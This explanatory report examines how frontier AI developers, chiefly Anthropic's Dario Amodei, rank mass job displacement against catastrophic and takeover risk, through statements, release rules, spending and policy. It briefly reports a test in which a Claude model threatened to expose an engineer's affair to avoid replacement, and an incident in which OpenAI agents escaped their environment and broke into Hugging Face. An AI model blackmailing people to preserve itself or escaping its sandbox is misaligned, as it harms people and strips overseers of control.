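# How frontier AI companies weigh job losses against catastrophic risk

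## The two concerns and how to tell which comes first

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems warn the public about two dangers from their own products. AI may put large numbers of people out of work within a few years. It may also cause a disaster, either because someone uses it as a weapon or because people lose control of it. Leaders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have repeatedly given both warnings, and other companies have given at least the second. The companies seldom say which danger worries them more.

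A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are all frontier developers. The group is small because training is expensive. In an early 2025 talk that the think tank Council on Foreign Relations published as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive counted at most five companies that had been able to produce such models, all of them American until the Chinese company DeepSeek caught up. California law defines the term by computing power. Under the statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, so a company some way behind the leaders can still qualify.

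The warnings about job losses and catastrophic risk start from the same forecast. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. An employer could use such a model to replace staff, and a terrorist group could use it to do the work of scientists it cannot recruit. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei described a danger level at which a model would let an unskilled person do what now takes a PhD in virology. The same ability could let a laboratory employ fewer virologists.

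Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, gave the US Senate three reasons to build powerful AI despite the risks: the benefits would be profound, American restraint would hand the technology to adversaries, and the best protections against powerful AI often require powerful AI. Critics add a commercial reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that while Amodei was calling for a slowdown, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Revenue on that scale would probably have to come largely from work that people now do for pay, so the warning about jobs overlaps with the sales pitch. That does not make the warning false, but it is a reason to look beyond what the companies say.

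### Kinds of job loss and kinds of disaster

Labour displacement means that workers lose jobs, or never get hired, because AI does the work. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI cost 70% of the human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points, more through layoffs than through reduced hiring. When AI cost the same as a person, unemployment rose by 9.2 points, entirely because firms hired fewer people; they dismissed nobody. The simulation cannot predict how many jobs real firms will cut, but it shows that a company could truthfully report no AI layoffs while its AI kept many people out of work.

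Pay can fall too. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) describes how people can keep their jobs but earn less, because the employer now has AI as an alternative. Unemployment figures would not show this loss.

How long the damage lasts matters as much as its size. In its June 2026 Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes a temporary shock, after which the labour market settles again, from an enduring restructuring, in which demand for human labour stays significantly lower. The COVID-19 pandemic was a temporary shock. Anthropic notes in a separate study of AI's labour-market effects that unemployment jumped sharply in the pandemic's early weeks. It fell again as businesses reopened.

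Enduring displacement could occur if AI took over bookkeeping and, at about the same time, the clerical and customer-service jobs that bookkeepers might have moved to. Retraining would then do little good. The loss of bookkeeping alone would not be enough if former bookkeepers soon found other work, because the economy as a whole would have recovered. Still, the permanent loss of whole job categories makes recovery harder. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) contrasts this loss with an ordinary recession, where displaced workers can typically expect to return to similar roles.

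Catastrophic risk is the risk of sudden or irreversible harm on a very large scale. California's legal definition is narrower, though its threshold for harm is low. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few specified things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Mass unemployment falls outside this definition, however severe, because it isn't a single incident and replacing workers isn't one of the specified actions.

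Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. If someone used AI to help start a pandemic, and it killed a million people before health services contained it, that would be catastrophic but not existential. A permanent takeover by AI systems would be existential even if the takeover itself killed few people. Amodei draws a similar distinction in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026. He compares current models to cars and aeroplanes, which can kill many people, and possible later models to nuclear materials, "a threat to humanity rather than 'just' a threat to public safety".

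### Where jobs stood in the 2023 order of risks

At a conference on 10 July 2023, Amodei sorted the dangers of AI by when they would arrive (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). Short-term risks were problems such as bias and misinformation. Medium-term risks would come "in a couple years", when models good at science and engineering could help people do "very bad things". Long-term risks would come from models that act in the world and become hard to stop, with existential risk at the far end. Oreskovic's account of the list does not mention jobs.

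Jobs came up briefly two weeks later, in Amodei's written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, dated 25 July. He set out the same three periods, now putting the medium term at two to three years, and added that some concerns, "like AI's effects on employment", do not fit neatly into one period and would probably take a different form in each. The testimony does not mention employment anywhere else. The 2023 order therefore left jobs out rather than ranking them last.

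Amodei considered how severe each risk was as well as how soon it might arrive. He asked the senators to pay most attention to the medium term, and above all to biological weapons. According to Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023), he told them that this period held the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity". Bias was already present but less severe. Loss of control might be worse than anything else, but it seemed distant and abstract, and he thought it best to approach it by working on nearer problems as practice.

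He applied the same reasoning to the tests he wanted for new models before release. National security risks should have "top priority", but the tests could also cover bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety, copyright and a model's capacity to escape control. Employment was missing again, but this is weak evidence of his priorities, because it is much harder to design a laboratory test that shows how many employers will stop hiring than one that shows whether a model helps with a dangerous pathogen.

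### Why "near-term" and "long-run" no longer fit

By late 2026 it was no longer accurate to call job losses the near-term problem and catastrophe the long-run one, as people often do. That shorthand was defensible for loss of control in 2023, but the two to three years of Amodei's medium term had since passed, and the events he had placed in the long term were much closer.

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but could also be considerably further off. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a blog post hostile to Anthropic, reports that in September he warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes the incident behind the warning, in which OpenAI agents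 escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Amodei's call to slow down, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in *Pacing the frontier*, Reece, 2026). Pacing here means slowing the growth of models' abilities so that safety work can keep up.

The warnings about jobs cover the same few years. Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, reported in November that Amodei expected AI might replace some entry-level white-collar jobs within that time. That same week, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns* (2026) reported a far more extreme view from Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, that superhuman AI would arrive by the end of 2027 and leave almost everyone permanently unemployable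 and living on welfare. This was one employee's view, not a company forecast, but it traces both dangers to the same cause and the same date.

Amodei's warnings put catastrophic risk before job losses, which reverses the usual practice of calling job losses the near-term concern and catastrophe the long-term one. His horizon is five years for the job losses and at most one year for the swarm of agents. He has a great deal at stake, and any of these forecasts may be wrong. But how a company weighs the two dangers depends on what its leaders expect, and they no longer expect a comfortable gap between the two.

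The labels also confuse when a harm starts with how long it lasts, as they did in 2023. Anthropic's economic framework cites US evidence that entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI have already seen weaker employment growth. If that is the start of enduring displacement, the harm began early but will last, whereas a large cyberattack might come later and be over in a month. Either could be called the "long-run" problem.

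### Four places where a ranking can show

If timing does not settle which concern comes first, a company's ranking can still show in its statements, its rules for releasing models, its actual release decisions, its spending, and its policy proposals. A ranking is stated if the company or its leader has put it into words, and inferred if an observer has to work it out from the other evidence. Inferred rankings are easy to get wrong.

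Statements are the most direct evidence of which concern comes first, and the easiest to produce. A sentence such as "this risk comes first" shows what the speaker was willing to say that day, but it may not hold for long. Fortune (2026) followed Amodei's language on jobs through the first half of the year. In January he warned of a lasting underclass of unemployed or very-low-wage workers, in May he stressed how automation multiplies what each worker can do, and in June he suggested that enduring job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. The May remarks alone would give a different impression of his views.

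How long a speaker spends on a subject is even weaker evidence. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei talked about jobs at length, but the moderator had asked him about them. He said he had "a fair amount of concern" and expected AI eventually to do everything that people can. When he explained what would oblige Anthropic to put stricter safeguards on a model, his examples were chemical, biological and radiological weapons. A long passage on jobs shows that the speaker or the audience takes the subject seriously, but not that concern about job losses can delay a product.

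Telling which concern comes first requires looking at a company's release rules. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it must do before releasing a model that has them. Release here means making a model available to customers or the public, not training it or using it inside the company. If a harm is absent from the framework, nothing there obliges the company to hold a model back over it. This is strong evidence of the company's priorities, but only for release decisions. A company might consider mass unemployment just as bad as a cyberattack and still think that tax policy is a better answer to it than delaying a product.

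The law complicates the inference further. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, but the same statute has no matching requirement for jobs, so a framework written today partly reflects a legal requirement. This can't be the whole explanation, because the statute records that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily.

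Release decisions are better evidence than rules, because holding back a finished model costs money. Amodei says that Anthropic delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because the company was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He believes the delay had real commercial consequences. If his account is right, Anthropic put safety ahead of a business interest at least once. But he is the company's chief executive, and he gave this account years later, in reply to a question about whether Anthropic's mission was just marketing. Outsiders rarely see the other reasons a company may have had for waiting.

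A company's decision not to delay a release is harder to interpret. If it releases a model that it expects to cost many people their jobs, it may be indifferent to those losses. Anthropic offers another explanation in its economic framework, which is that a company that holds back alone loses its customers to rivals. But companies sometimes hold back models that help with cyberattacks, even though rivals will release such models too. Competition alone therefore doesn't justify treating the two cases differently, and a developer that cites it only for job losses needs to explain how they differ. One good reason may be that a single model in the wrong hands can be enough for an attack, whereas job losses build up across many models and thousands of employers, so one company's delay would save few jobs.

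Money and policy proposals are the last kind of evidence and the easiest to overrate. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* announced $350 million for the jobs problem, with $200 million for research on public policies and $150 million for an early-career fellowship programme. This shows that the problem has a budget, but not how it ranks against catastrophic risk. Judging that would also require knowing what the company spends on preventing catastrophe, counted in the same way, and how both figures compare with what it spends on making its models more capable. Companies may also give money partly to gain goodwill.

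Proposals for new laws are also weaker evidence of a company's priorities, since governments would bear much of the cost. A company can recommend better unemployment insurance without changing its own products, whereas a proposal to let a regulator block those products would restrict the company itself. Comparing the restrictions a developer would accept on itself to address job losses and catastrophic risk is therefore more revealing than counting the pages it has written about each.

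## What Anthropic has said about jobs and catastrophe

In March 2023, four months before Amodei's Senate testimony, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* gave two reasons for concern about AI. The first was that nobody might know how to build a reliable system once it was nearly as intelligent as its designers, who would be like chess novices trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Anthropic called this the technical alignment problem, where alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. The second was that rapid progress in AI would disrupt employment, the wider economy, and the balance of power within and between nations.

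Anthropic wrote in 2023 that these disruptions "could be catastrophic in their own right" and could also make it harder to build AI carefully. It expected both sources of risk to be very significant if progress was rapid, and it did not rank them. It is unclear whether "catastrophic" applied to job losses alone, because Anthropic mentioned employment together with shifts of power between nations, which could mean war.

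Later in the same document, Anthropic comes closest to ranking these risks when it describes three ways the future might turn out. In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are already largely good enough to make advanced AI safe, and the main risks are toxic output, deliberate misuse, and harm from changes such as widespread automation and shifts in international power. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic lists automation as a main risk only in the optimistic scenario, where it says the stakes of its actions are "(fortunately) much lower".

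Anthropic's claim was only about the stakes of its own work, much of which aims to prevent safety failures. That work would matter less in a world without such failures, even if unemployment there were terrible.

Anthropic's proposed remedies show its priorities more clearly. For the harms of automation, it called for a good deal of research by AI companies, universities and civil society groups. For a future close to the pessimistic scenario, it was prepared to consider "halting AI progress in the meantime". It also warned that signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, and concluded that it should always act as though it might be in one until it had enough evidence otherwise. A company could follow this rule, which puts catastrophe first, even if it believed mass unemployment was more likely.

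Anthropic thought most or all knowledge work might become automatable in the not-too-distant future, and said it might prefer a transition that took centuries.

### Two numbers from 2025

Amodei's best-known forecast about jobs dates from 28 May 2025. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said in an interview that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The "half" refers to junior positions in fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting, though people often repeat it as a prediction that half of all jobs will go. The forecast is also worded as something that "could" happen, with no probability attached. Taken literally, the period runs from May 2026 to May 2030.

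"Wipe out" was Axios' paraphrase. When Amodei restated the forecast in January 2026, he wrote that AI could "displace" half of these jobs, and a few pages later he described the same jobs as "being disrupted". A disrupted job may still exist, so anyone checking the forecast in 2030 will have to decide whether to count a junior analyst who still has a job but spends the day correcting an AI system's work.

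In the May interview, Amodei also described a future, "very possible" in Axios's words, in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year, the budget balances, and 20% of people have no job. It resembles the optimistic scenario of 2023, in which AI systems behave safely, so automation becomes a concern. Amodei did not say whether he would worry more about this future or one in which the systems misbehave. Axios itself raised the second possibility, noting that Anthropic had just published tests in which its new Claude 4 model threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced.

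He told Axios that he was speaking out about jobs because most workers were "unaware that this is about to happen" and AI companies had a duty to be honest with them. He may therefore raise the subject often because the public neglects it, rather than because it worries him most.

At a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, Amodei estimated the chance of catastrophe. Axios' *Amodei on AI* reports that the interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster, and specifically that it destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

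He did not say what "badly" covers. His figures add up to 100%, which leaves no separate category for a mixed outcome like the one he had described in May, with cancer cured and a fifth of people out of work. If "badly" means the end of humanity, as the question implied, that outcome would have to count as going really, really well. If it also includes a lasting dictatorship or a permanent underclass, his estimate for extinction alone is smaller, and he didn't give it. He was probably giving a round answer to a question he disliked, and had not classified every possible future as one or the other.

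Neither the 25% estimate nor the forecast about entry-level jobs ranks the two dangers. They also can't be compared to see which is bigger, because it's unclear what event the 25% refers to, and the jobs forecast, though fairly clear about what would happen, doesn't include a probability.

### The five risks of January 2026

Amodei's fullest account of what worries him is *The Adolescence of Technology*, the January 2026 essay that defined powerful AI. Amodei asks the reader to imagine that around 2027 a new country appears, with 50 million inhabitants who are all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and who think far faster than ordinary people. He then asks what a national security adviser should worry about, and gives five answers:

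1. Autonomy risks. The country may have goals of its own, and it may be able to dominate the world by force or influence.
2. Misuse for destruction. The inhabitants may do whatever anyone tells them, in which case terrorists could use them to kill on a much larger scale.
3. Misuse for seizing power. A dictator or a company may control the country and use it to dominate everyone else.
4. Economic disruption. The country may be entirely peaceful and still cause mass unemployment, or concentrate wealth in very few hands, just by being so productive.
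5. Indirect effects. The new technology may change the world so quickly that society becomes unstable in ways nobody foresaw.

Jobs are fourth of the five classes, but Amodei never says that the order reflects severity. He does say so elsewhere in the essay, where his list of who might use AI to seize power opens with the words "In order of severity" and runs from the Chinese Communist Party at the top to AI companies at the bottom. His one direct comparison between the five classes goes against the numbering. He writes that people should worry "likely substantially more so" about AI as a means of seizing power, which is third, than about its use by individuals and small groups to cause destruction, which is second.

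Amodei takes up each class of risk on the assumption that the world has dealt with the ones before it. He discusses terrorists on the assumption that AI systems are under control, and he reaches the economy only "if we put aside security risks or assume they have been solved". There is some logic to this order, since the unemployment rate would hardly matter after an AI takeover, while a takeover would still matter in a country with high unemployment. That gives the security risks a kind of priority, but it doesn't make them more likely or settle where additional money and researchers should go.

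One passage suggests what Amodei means by a severe risk. He says he spends more time on biological weapons than on cyberattacks because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them. He doesn't apply these two tests to job losses, where they would give conflicting answers. Job losses would rank well below a pandemic on deaths, since losing a job rarely kills anyone, but they would rank high on difficulty of defense, because he regards every remedy he proposes for them as a way to buy time until AI can do everything.

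Amodei also warns that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", but he still indicates what he expects. He rejects the view that AI systems are bound to turn against people, or even that theory shows this to be probable, but calls it "a real risk with a measurable probability". He is much more confident in his forecast for the labour market. It might recover from AI as it has from earlier technologies, he writes, "but I would bet pretty strongly against it". He therefore seems to consider a severe shock to employment more likely than a takeover by AI, even though he discusses the takeover first.

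### Why he expects AI to differ from earlier machines

The bet needs justifying because history offers evidence against it. Amodei gives the example of farming, where better ploughs first made people more productive at parts of the job and raised their wages. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole tasks, but the remaining work became more valuable and farmers continued to prosper. Farm employment collapsed only when machines such as the combine harvester did nearly everything, and by then people could find work in factories. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago and only a few per cent do now, but the shift did not leave everyone else unemployed.

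Amodei gives four reasons to think that AI will break this pattern. The most obvious is speed. In two years, he says, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing all or nearly all the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. People cannot retrain that fast. But he concedes that speed alone would only make the transition unusually painful, since a labour market that reacts slowly may still recover.

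The breadth of AI's abilities is a more serious problem. AI would disrupt finance, consulting and law at the same time, so junior staff who lost jobs in one field could not easily move to another. Displaced farmers could take new factory jobs because machines couldn't yet do them, but workers displaced by AI may not have that option. AI increasingly matches people's general cognitive abilities, so it should also be good at the new jobs it creates. Amodei calls it "a general labor substitute for humans".

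His third reason is that AI seems to be advancing from lower to higher levels of ability, going from a mediocre programmer to a strong one to a very strong one. Earlier machines displaced people with a particular skill, who could learn another. If AI instead displaces people of lower general ability, retraining will not help them much, and Amodei thinks this could create the underclass he warns of.

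The last reason is that AI companies fix weaknesses in their products. New machines usually leave gaps for people to fill. If a widget machine needs people to load raw material, and loading takes 1% of the effort of making widgets by hand, the same workforce can make a hundred times as many widgets and everyone keeps a job. AI has gaps too, but developers measure them, collect examples of the tasks a model fails at, and train the next model on those examples. Early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people thought this flaw was permanent. Amodei says almost every such weakness gets fixed quickly, often within months.

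He responds to several objections. He agrees that some businesses will take years to adopt AI, which is why he allows up to five years for the entry-level jobs even though he suspects that powerful AI will arrive much sooner. But he thinks start-ups will either help slow companies adopt AI or put them out of business. To the objection that people might move into physical work, he responds that AI will speed up the development of robots and then control them. He is less sure about the objection that some jobs may need a human touch, though he notes that many people already find AI more patient than a therapist.

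Economists would probably object most strongly by citing comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour of the lawyer's time is worth more in court. By the same logic, people should find work even if AI is better at everything. Amodei replies that this logic fails when AI is vastly more productive than people, because even tiny costs of dealing with people can outweigh the gain. For example, an AI system 3,600 times as productive as a person can do the person's hour of work in one second. If explaining the task takes two seconds, the system loses time by handing it over. Even if the trade still makes sense, the wage may be very low.

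Amodei's four reasons do not all support the same conclusion. Speed is a reason to expect a severe but temporary shock. The case for lasting displacement rests mostly on breadth and the closing of gaps, that is, on the claim that AI will reproduce human cognition in general and not just a long list of skills. His evidence for this is strongest in programming, where developers can easily collect failures and check whether the next model avoids them. Progress might be slower in tasks like settling a dispute between neighbours, which offer fewer clean examples to train on. Amodei accepts that he may be wrong and that the labour market could prove resilient enough to adapt, but even then he expects a short-term shock of unprecedented size.

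### The Jevons remark of May 2026

Amodei sounded much more hopeful on 5 May 2026, at an Anthropic press briefing on financial services. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei appealed to the Jevons paradox. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that as steam engines became more efficient, Britain burned more coal, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Applied to jobs, the idea is that if AI makes a lawyer's work cheaper, people will buy more legal services, perhaps enough to employ as many lawyers as before.

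Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10%, which expands to fill their time. For example, if AI takes over 36 hours of an accountant's 40-hour week, four hours of work remain, perhaps advising clients and signing off accounts. If the accountant now spends all 40 hours on these tasks, they can serve ten times as many clients.

The number of accounting jobs then stays the same only if demand for accounting grows tenfold. The number of jobs afterwards equals the number before, multiplied by the share of the work left to people and by the factor by which demand grows. With a tenth of the work left to people, 30% of the jobs remain if demand triples, and employment doubles if demand grows twentyfold. Once AI does 99% of the work, demand has to grow a hundredfold to keep employment the same, and once AI does all of it, no jobs remain however much demand grows.

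At the same event he mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how much a system speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If AI does its 90% of the job instantly, the whole job still can't go more than ten times faster, because the person's 10% takes as long as before. People become the bottleneck, and employers have good reason to pay to relieve it. This reasoning holds only as long as there is some part of the job that AI can't do.

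He had already used the same 90% and 10% in January to describe the middle stage of farming, just before saying he doubted that pattern would repeat. In May he spent more time on the reassuring part of the argument, but according to Lichtenberg, he added almost at once that AI was moving faster than previous technologies, and that straining a system more than usual could produce "weird behaviors and this big disruption".

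Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the change of tone: Amodei had changed his mind because of new evidence, or the "bloodbath" language had become damaging to a company that was fighting a lawsuit with the Pentagon and facing an uncertain regulatory climate. The event itself may be enough to explain it. Amodei was sitting beside Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, at an event about AI in finance, one of the industries in his forecast, so he had an obvious reason to talk about how customers can do more with the staff they have. A change of mind also fits badly with his June essay, published a month later, where he wrote in a footnote that the pace of AI might overwhelm both the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage.

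The May remark does not mention catastrophe, so it isn't evidence of how he ranks the two dangers. It shows only that the tone of his warnings about jobs varies with the audience, while his argument has stayed much the same.

### The two claims of June 2026

In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that job displacement was among the most misunderstood subjects he had written about. He called enduring job displacement "undesirable and dangerous" and said people should do everything they can to minimise or prevent it. He also saw a "decent possibility" that AI would cause a lot of it anyway, because it may be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and of how broadly AI replicates human cognition.

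January's "bet pretty strongly" and June's weaker-sounding "decent possibility" refer to different things, and he could hold both views at once. In January he was betting that the labour market would not adjust in the usual way, and he would be right if the transition were long and painful, even if employment eventually recovered. The June phrase is about losses that never reverse.

The two June claims are harder to reconcile. If people should do everything they can to prevent enduring job loss, and the loss is intrinsic to the technology, the surest way to prevent it would be to build less AI or build it later. Amodei doesn't draw that conclusion. He says Anthropic works with customers to find uses for AI that let them do more with their existing staff, and he proposes government measures to slow job losses and support incomes. By contrast, he wants governments to be able to block a model's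 release over risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

He may think that people can adapt to job loss but not to those other dangers. He writes that any response to job loss has to provide both an income and a sense of purpose, and that purpose is "ultimately more important". He is "very optimistic" that people can find purpose even when AI does everything better, and points out that people still devote their lives to chess. On this view, a world without jobs could still be a good one if governments shared out the wealth and people found other things to strive for. It is far from certain that this would happen, but no similar remedy could help people who had died in a pandemic.

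In the June essay, Amodei still does not explicitly compare the two dangers. He lists public safety first and the economy second among five policy areas, and gives no reason for the order.

### Different views inside the company

Anthropic's staff do not all share Amodei's emphasis. Peter McCrory, its head of economics, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which Fortune presented as sharply at odds with Amodei's warnings. The two positions conflict less than Fortune suggested, because McCrory was describing current conditions, while Amodei's warnings were about the future. Amodei had also said in January that AI was probably not yet displacing jobs.

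Tao Lin, the safeguards researcher who expects superhuman AI by the end of 2027, came closer than Amodei to comparing the two dangers directly. *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become “Permanently Unemployable”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes from an interview Lin gave to Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Lin put the chance of an AI takeover at less than 50%. Lin called near-universal, permanent unemployment "the most predictable effect" and expected it to follow a brief period in which people moved to new occupations.

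Lin ranked the two outcomes only by likelihood, and did not say that permanent unemployment would be worse than a takeover. "Less than 50 percent" is also not very reassuring, because it is an upper limit that someone could honestly give while believing the true figure was 5% or 45%. A person who expects nearly everyone to lose their livelihood, and puts the chance of a takeover somewhere below 50%, may well consider the takeover the more urgent problem.

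Wilkins suspects a financial motive, since Lin spoke days before Anthropic sold shares to the public and its employees are partly paid in stock. He adds that evidence of mass job losses is scant and hard to separate from a wider economic slowdown. The weak evidence is a fair objection to Lin's confidence, though Lin was talking about systems that don't exist yet. The motive is harder to assess, because an AI that can do anyone's job is an attractive product, but a safeguards researcher putting the odds of an AI takeover at roughly even might worry investors.

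### What ranking the statements imply

Neither Anthropic nor Amodei says outright in these statements whether catastrophe or mass job loss is worse. Readers have to infer any ranking, and it depends on whether they compare likelihood or severity. Amodei treats job losses as more likely. He would bet on a severe shock to the labour market, while he describes an AI takeover as a real risk that is far from certain. Catastrophe ranks higher on severity, and the best evidence for this is how far he and Anthropic would go to prevent it. In 2023 Anthropic could imagine halting AI progress over a safety problem that nobody could solve, but it proposed research to address the harms of automation.

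The two orders are compatible. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that someone gives mass unemployment an 80% chance and a takeover a 5% chance. That person should still worry more about the takeover if it would be more than sixteen times as bad. Amodei has never published such a calculation, and his 25% figure isn't a basis for one because he didn't say what it covers.

Amodei's latest remarks fit the same pattern, except that he now also treats job losses as a possible reason to introduce AI into workplaces more slowly. When he called for a slowdown in September 2026, he argued that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). In December he said that employment risks might limit how fast AI is deployed in the United States, as EconoTimes'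 *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) reports. He set a much stricter condition for a pause in developing the models themselves, a verifiable global freeze that includes China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

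## What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers have said

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has come closer than Amodei to saying whether job losses or catastrophic risk worries him more. He spoke to CNN at a festival in London in June 2025, a week after Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs. Eadicicco and Stewart report in *Google’s DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI* that he wasn't too worried about mass job losses. His main concern was that powerful AI would fall into the wrong hands, and he also worried that autonomous systems would lack the guardrails needed to keep them under control.

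Part of this ranking comes from the reporters. They quote Hassabis calling misuse and loss of control "important, challenging" risks, but the comparison with jobs appears only in their summary. He did give a reason for being calmer about work. "Usually what happens is new, even better jobs arrive," he said, adding, "We'll see if that happens this time." He also thought society would have to find a way to distribute the extra output that AI produces, so he treated job loss partly as a problem of sharing a benefit.

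Hassabis's ranking therefore depends on an economic forecast that Amodei thinks is probably wrong. Hassabis said he doubted that mass unemployment would happen, but he did not say it would be less serious than misuse if it did. Someone who shared his fear of misuse but expected the labour market to break down might rank the two differently.

Hassabis had put the two subjects in the same order four months earlier. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he asked how to stop bad actors from using general-purpose technology for harm. He then said that economists, philosophers and social scientists should spend more time on what the world should be like "even if we get everything right". Amodei's January 2026 essay also discusses security first.

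Hassabis has since become a little less relaxed about jobs. On a panel with Amodei at Davos in January 2026, he said he expected AI to begin affecting entry-level jobs and internships that year. This was still milder than Amodei's view, and other CEOs also took a milder view, judging by the title of Kahn (2026), *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn’t coming for jobs as fast*. In June he told an audience at Stanford that DeepMind's original plan, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, had gone "unbelievably well" (McDowell, 2026).

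### OpenAI

Sam Altman's position is less clear, because he has discussed job losses and catastrophic risk at different times and with different audiences. He most recently addressed catastrophic risk in September 2026, when he agreed with Amodei that the industry should pace the frontier. In June, when OpenAI announced that it had filed to sell shares, he published a long post about a third danger, the concentration of power. He argued that AI should be broadly distributed and that a handful of companies or governments should not control it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). This is in tension with Hassabis's main worry, since the more people have powerful AI, the more likely it is that one of them will misuse it.

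In an interview with the head of Commonwealth Bank of Australia on 26 May 2026, Sam Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*). He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and was "delighted" that it had not.

Altman took back less than Rogelberg suggests by calling this a reversal. A year earlier, he had said on his brother's podcast that a lot of jobs would go away, but also that people had always been good at finding new things to do and that he didn't believe this would ever run out. He did not predict lasting displacement there. He was wrong about the speed of job losses. In May, he also said that the risk he had warned about "still may" materialise.

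One of his reasons for the change was his own experience with AI. He had tried letting it answer his email and Slack messages, then went back to writing some of them himself because people care about dealing with other people. He said this had made him think that "the jobs picture is likely to be very different than we thought". This is thin evidence, because people who write to the head of OpenAI want to hear from him in particular, whereas few customers care which junior analyst prepared a spreadsheet.

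Altman has used much stronger language about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In a February 2015 blog post, months before he helped found OpenAI, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 he, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not mention unemployment. Altman's language suggests that he would put catastrophe first, but this is an inference from comparing a remark from 2015 with one from 2026, and he may have changed his mind about the first as he did about the second.

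### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has made one of the most aggressive forecasts about work. Rogelberg reported in May 2026 that Suleyman expected AI to be able to automate most white-collar work within 18 months, though employers might take much longer to use it that way. On catastrophic risk, Suleyman announced in November 2025 that Microsoft would pursue what he called humanist superintelligence, designed to stay under human control.

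Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presents job loss as something other companies want. In a July 2025 essay, he wrote that Meta aimed to give everyone a personal superintelligence to help them pursue their own goals. By contrast, he said, others in the industry wanted to automate all valuable work and have humanity live on handouts from the proceeds. He mentioned safety briefly, writing that superintelligence would raise new concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

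Meta's conduct is less distinctive than Zuckerberg's essay. A tool that gives each person more power can also let an employer manage with fewer people. Eadicicco and Stewart note that in April 2025 Zuckerberg expected AI to write half of Meta's code by 2026, and Rogelberg lists Meta among the companies that cited AI as a reason for cutting staff in 2026.

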